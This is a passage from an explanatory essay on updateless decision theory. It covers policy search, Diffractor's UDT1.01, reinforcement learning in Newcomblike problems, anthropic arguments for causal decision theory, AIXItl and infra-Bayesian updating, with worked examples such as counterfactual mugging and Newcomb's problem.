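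The search behaves differently if both copies see the same thing. The policy then has only one entry, so changing it switches both copies to B at once. But an agent that reasons causally considers changing its own act while the other copy keeps to the plan, and it stays at A. If each copy independently chooses B with probability q, expected utility is

2q² + (1 − q)².

The slope is 6q − 2. An agent that follows the slope uphill ends at A if q starts below 1/3 and at B if q starts above it. At exactly 1/3 the slope is zero, so the policy passes the causal test described earlier, which requires that no small shift towards any act would help. Yet its expected utility is 2/3, the lowest for any q.

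Some methods find policies that pass this test much faster than others. Tewolde and colleagues recommend regret matching, which keeps a running total for each act of how much better the agent would have done by taking it. The agent then chooses acts with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, takes a small step uphill and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. In their experiments, regret matching consistently beat it, often by orders of magnitude. But a faster method can still stop at A, because A passes the test.

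### UDT1.01 and the influence of each act

Diffractor's UDT1.01 attempts to make the search manageable by limiting how the environment can respond to a policy. Without such a limit, no method can do much better than trying every policy. As *UDT1.01* points out, for any policy there is an environment that gives a good outcome if the agent follows that policy in every conceivable situation and a terrible outcome otherwise. An agent that has tried a million other policies in this environment has learned almost nothing about which policy to follow.

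Diffractor therefore assumes that the effects of different responses on the probability of each observation are additive. If paying in one situation raises the probability of an observation by three percentage points, it does so whatever the agent does elsewhere. The agent can then estimate each response's effect separately, without considering every combination of responses.

The counterfactual mugging satisfies this assumption, because the probability of the prize after heads rises in proportion to the probability of paying after tails. The assumption fails if a predictor rewards a combination of responses, as in the two-copies example or the 3-SAT problem. The agent can still apply the method by guessing what its policy is and estimating the effects of small changes to it. The effects of small enough changes nearly add up, but the estimates may be badly wrong for large changes.

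The assumption greatly reduces how much the agent has to specify. With a acts, k possible observations at each step and n steps, Diffractor's rough counts are:

| What the agent specifies | Quantity of numbers | With a = 2, k = 2, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| How every policy affects every observation | a^(k^n) · k^(n+1) | A number with 312 digits |
| How each response affects each observation | a · k^(2n+1) | About 4.2 million |
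| How each response affects expected utility | a · k^n | About 2,000 |

The last row comes from *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, which observes that an agent can know that a habit tends to help without knowing exactly when. For example, refusing to reveal secrets may be a good policy in general even if the agent can't trace its effect on every situation. With two possible observations, the count still doubles with each extra step. Grouping similar situations could reduce the count much further, but Diffractor knows of no principled way to choose the groups.

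Influence also helps show when an early plan controls later behaviour. Suppose an agent's act in a situation with a prior probability of 1% changes the probability of some event at the start by three percentage points. If the stakes are similar, the effect at the start matters more than the effect in the agent's own branch, but the reverse would be true if the situation had a prior probability of 20%.

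The additive assumption also limits this kind of control, because the total influence of all responses on any one observation can be at most 100 percentage points. If 40 responses could each raise the probability of an observation by three points, a policy that made all 40 changes would raise it by 120 points, which is impossible. This rules out an environment in which one early event depends heavily on every later response, but it allows the weekly mugging, in which each prize depends on the response to a different demand.

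### Acting on the slope

Additive effects on probabilities do not guarantee additive effects on utility. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability p that the agent fights, so expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

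The best value of p is 1/4, which is worth 9/16. Always taking the safe reward is worth 1/2, and always fighting is worth 0.

Diffractor suggests that the agent estimate its own probability of fighting and then take whichever act would be better to make slightly more likely. The agent fights if its estimate is below 1/4 and takes the safe reward if it is above. If the agent predicts itself well, its estimate should settle near 1/4, and it then fights about a quarter of the time without a source of random numbers.

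The same rule can keep both copies choosing A. If the agent thinks each copy chooses B with 20% probability, the slope is −0.8, so the agent chooses A, which confirms that B is unlikely. Diffractor expects such traps to matter less when a policy has a huge number of entries, because there are more directions to improve it in. The example with 100 pairs is a reason to doubt this, since each added pair brings its own trap.

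### Observations that no one planned for

A policy can list responses to what the agent might see, but choosing the policy requires calculations whose results the agent does not know in advance. Suppose the agent calculates that paying Omega raises the chance of a prize by 40 percentage points. This result affects its choice just as an observation would. Diffractor calls such results unplanned observations. The policy could also list a response to each possible result, but choosing those responses would require further calculations.

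UDT1.01 uses these results when they arrive, but it doesn't always use the agent's latest beliefs to judge their consequences. It adds up four kinds of terms:

- For effects on the future, it uses the agent's present beliefs.
- For effects on the past, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self whose situation depends on the choice, such as the traveller waiting for a lift in Parfit's hitchhiker.
- For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of the most recent earlier self that didn't yet know which branch would occur. In the mugging, this is the agent just before the toss.
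- A correction covers mistakes that earlier selves expected later selves to make, such as ignoring the special value of an early commitment.

The agent's earlier beliefs influence its decision but don't determine it. Before the toss, the agent may have thought that being willing to pay was worth thousands of dollars. If it then learns that it needs the $100 for a friend's emergency treatment, the loss may outweigh that benefit. A policy that covered every emergency could give the same answer, but the agent didn't need to write one.

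Under strong assumptions, Diffractor shows that, however an agent responds to planned observations, giving slightly more probability to UDT1.01 for handling unplanned ones does at least as well as giving that probability to any other procedure. The result covers only small changes, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the best complete policy.

UDT1.01 generally favours waiting to decide, because the agent can then fit its act to what it has learned in the meantime. Diffractor's argument for waiting assumes that waiting does not reduce the expected value of an act. That assumption fails if an opponent can see a commitment made now but can't predict what the agent would decide later. It also fails if the agent expects its later estimates to be worse. In either case, the agent may have good reason to commit early. UDT1.01 includes its correction term to allow for this.

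To use earlier beliefs, the agent also has to work out what an earlier self would have believed about a question it never considered. A later post in the *UDT1.01* series suggests giving the earlier self extra thinking time proportional to the question's length. The earlier self could then see that 206,892,346 is even, so the agent would refuse to pay in a mugging based on that fact. The agent would pay in a mugging based on the trillionth digit of π, which the earlier self would not have time to compute.

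A standard logical inductor, the market that assigns prices to mathematical statements, cannot answer such questions one at a time, because the price of each statement may depend on the prices of all the others and the market has to check that no trader overspends across all of them. Diffractor's solution sorts statements into levels by length. Traders betting at one level can use prices only from that level and those below, and can carry only a limited amount of money to higher levels. The market can then work out any given price in a finite number of steps. Even with this change, Diffractor could not combine a logical inductor with UDT1.01 satisfactorily.

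### Learning from rewards

An agent might avoid these calculations by learning which acts bring the highest rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this approach in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its acts. In the paper's example, other drivers who learn that a type of self-driving car is very cautious may cut in front of it more often, even when it happens to be driving aggressively.

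Bell and colleagues extend the Markov decision process described earlier by letting rewards and changes of state depend on the whole policy. The learner estimates the reward from each act in each state and increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if the learner's estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable, meaning that every act the policy uses has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows the policy.

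Their version of Newcomb's problem shows what this can cost. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the large box. Taking only that box has an expected reward of 10p, and taking both has an expected reward of 10p + 5. Whatever policy the agent follows, taking both boxes looks better by 5. But the policy as a whole is worth

10p² + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

Always taking the large box alone is therefore worth 10, while always taking both is worth 5. A learner that keeps trying both acts can settle only on taking both. A learner that stops exploring early enough may settle on the large box alone, because it never accurately estimates the value of taking both.

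The same reasoning applies to a repeated counterfactual mugging with a new coin each time. When Omega asks for money, paying brings −$100 and refusing brings $0. The prizes come after heads, which is a different state, so they don't raise the estimated value of paying after tails. Such a learner settles on refusing and gets nothing, while a policy of paying would earn $4,950 per game on average.

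Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will go to and waits there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value can't settle on this policy, because it never gives both cities equal probability. A softmax learner chooses the two acts with similar probabilities if their estimated values are close, and its temperature setting controls how random its choices are.

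Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a version of Death in Damascus where escaping is worth 10, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, and meeting him in Damascus is worth 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, for an average of about 6.67. The temperature after n steps was n^−α, so a larger α made the learner's choices less random sooner. For each value of α they ran 20,000 trials, or 510,000 for closely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55, and checked the learner's estimates after 5,000 steps. The learner reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the results changed abruptly near α = 0.5.

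Bell and colleagues also tested a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent that chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. Always playing one move guarantees draws and a reward of 0. But when the learner plays rock, paper looks better, and once it plays paper, scissors looks better. Choosing all three equally is ratifiable, but it is worth −3. In five runs of a learner that explored 1% of the time, the move it chose most often kept changing, and it stayed with each one for longer and longer. They suspected that neither kind of learner ever settles in this game, but had not proved it.

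One alternative is to estimate the value of each policy instead of each act. In the repeated mugging, a learner that tried "always pay" and "always refuse" for long enough would see that paying earns more. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners come to prefer the best policy among those they consider. But in larger problems, the learner again has too many policies to try, and it gets no evidence about worlds that never occur.

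### Believing that one may be a simulation

A causal agent may pay Omega if it suspects that it is Omega's copy, and the same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. If the agent gives even odds to being the predictor's simulation, leaving the small box has an expected value $499,500 higher than taking both.

The method also works with a less accurate predictor. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent after tails and guesses at random after heads, so it is right 75% of the time. The agent could be real after heads, real after tails or simulated after tails, and the expected number of agents in each case is one half. If the agent gives the three cases equal probability, it has a 1/3 probability of being simulated. Leaving the small box is then worth about $333,333 − $667, or $332,667, more than taking both.

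The prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and Theodora shows why passing the causal test is not enough. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can model each decision as depending on three simulations of herself. Since there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, she gives probability 6/7 to being simulated. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* finds three policies that pass the test:

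| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Her expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best possible, while the middle one is the worst. An agent that checks only whether its policy passes could stop at any of the three. It would have to compare their expected utilities to choose among them, which still requires evaluating policies under the prior.

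The simulation model works only if a finite number of simulations can reproduce how other agents respond. The paper also gives two methods for more complicated responses, if these change smoothly with the agent's policy. One uses simulations that match only the effects of small changes to the policy. The other, called Generalised Generalised Thirding, assigns beliefs about the agent's location without assuming any simulations. Under both methods, every ex ante optimal policy passes the causal test.

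A sudden jump in the response can make all of these methods fail. For example, suppose Omega awards the prize only if the agent would pay with at least 90% probability. The best policy is to pay exactly 90% of the time. Paying slightly more often costs a little more, but paying slightly less often forfeits the prize, so no single slope describes the effect of a small change. According to the paper, no reasonable theory of such beliefs makes the best policy pass in every problem with jumps.

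### Searching through short programs

Hutter also described AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time. It works as follows:

1. Before it acts, AIXItl checks all proofs up to a chosen length. It looks for programs that provably never overstate how much reward they will get.
2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long.
3. At each step, it gives every remaining program the history so far and lets it run for at most t operations. Each program returns an act and a claim about future reward.
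4. It takes the act recommended by the program with the highest claim.

AIXItl does at least as well, by its own measure of expected reward, as any program within these limits whose reward estimates can be shown to be sound by a short enough proof. Computation per step grows in proportion to t · 2^l. If each program needs a millionth of a second, a step takes about 18 minutes with a limit of 30 bits and about 40 quadrillion years with a limit of 100 bits. The proof search before the first step also takes exponentially longer as the permitted proof length increases. Even with time to run everything, AIXItl will exclude an excellent program if it can't find a proof that the program's reward estimates are sound.

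Like AIXI, AIXItl judges future reward given the history it has seen, so it would not pay Omega after tails. An updateless version could instead choose one program before observing anything, using proved claims about each program's expected utility under the prior. A short program can describe a policy with billions of entries, so the agent would not have to list them. It would still need to compare an enormous number of programs, and proving a program's expected utility could be harder than running it.

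### Updating as a way to save computation

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski's Bayesian critic suggests that agents with limited computing power may need to update, because adopting new beliefs can take less computation than working out in advance how every possible policy would respond to them. For thirty rounds of yes-or-no observations, a complete policy needs about 2.1 billion entries, while an updating agent chooses only the thirty acts it takes. If its acts in one branch don't affect payoffs in another, it loses nothing by not planning the others.

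Demski accepts this as one way to think about updating, but worries that it treats UDT as an ideal that real agents can only approximate. An agent that doubts its prior, like the AI choosing between two candidate human priors, would still have a reason to update no matter how much computing power it had.

An agent can update without completely ignoring other branches. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* describes an update rule from Kosoy's infra-Bayesian framework, in which an agent chooses the policy with the best worst case across a set of environments. After an observation, the agent keeps, for each environment, the probability of reaching its present situation, a description of what happens next, and the expected utility from cases where it never reaches this situation.

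For the mugging, the set can contain one environment in which Omega predicts payment and another in which it predicts refusal. A wrong prediction brings an enormous reward, so the prediction is always correct in the worst case. After the coin lands tails, the agent weights the tails branch by its probability of 1/2 and adds $5,000 from the heads branch if Omega predicted payment. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × (−100) + 5,000 = $4,950 in the worst case, while refusing is worth nothing. The agent pays after updating because the update keeps the value of the heads branch.

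Under Kosoy's rule, the agent does not have to replan every future response, but it still has to know how it would act in cases where its present situation never arises. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), building on work by Bell and colleagues, implements such an agent for decision problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes. Problems that small do not involve the history-dependent policies that make UDT computationally demanding.

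Ordinary updating takes less computation because it ignores the value of other branches entirely. That value can matter more as the agent observes more, because the prior weight of the agent's own branch shrinks. After thirty tosses of a fair coin, any particular sequence has a prior probability of about one in a billion, so a $100 loss after that sequence lowers expected value under the prior by only about a ten-millionth of a dollar. If a predictor's payments in other branches depend on what the agent would do after those thirty tosses, an agent that updates to save computation may lose far more expected value than that.
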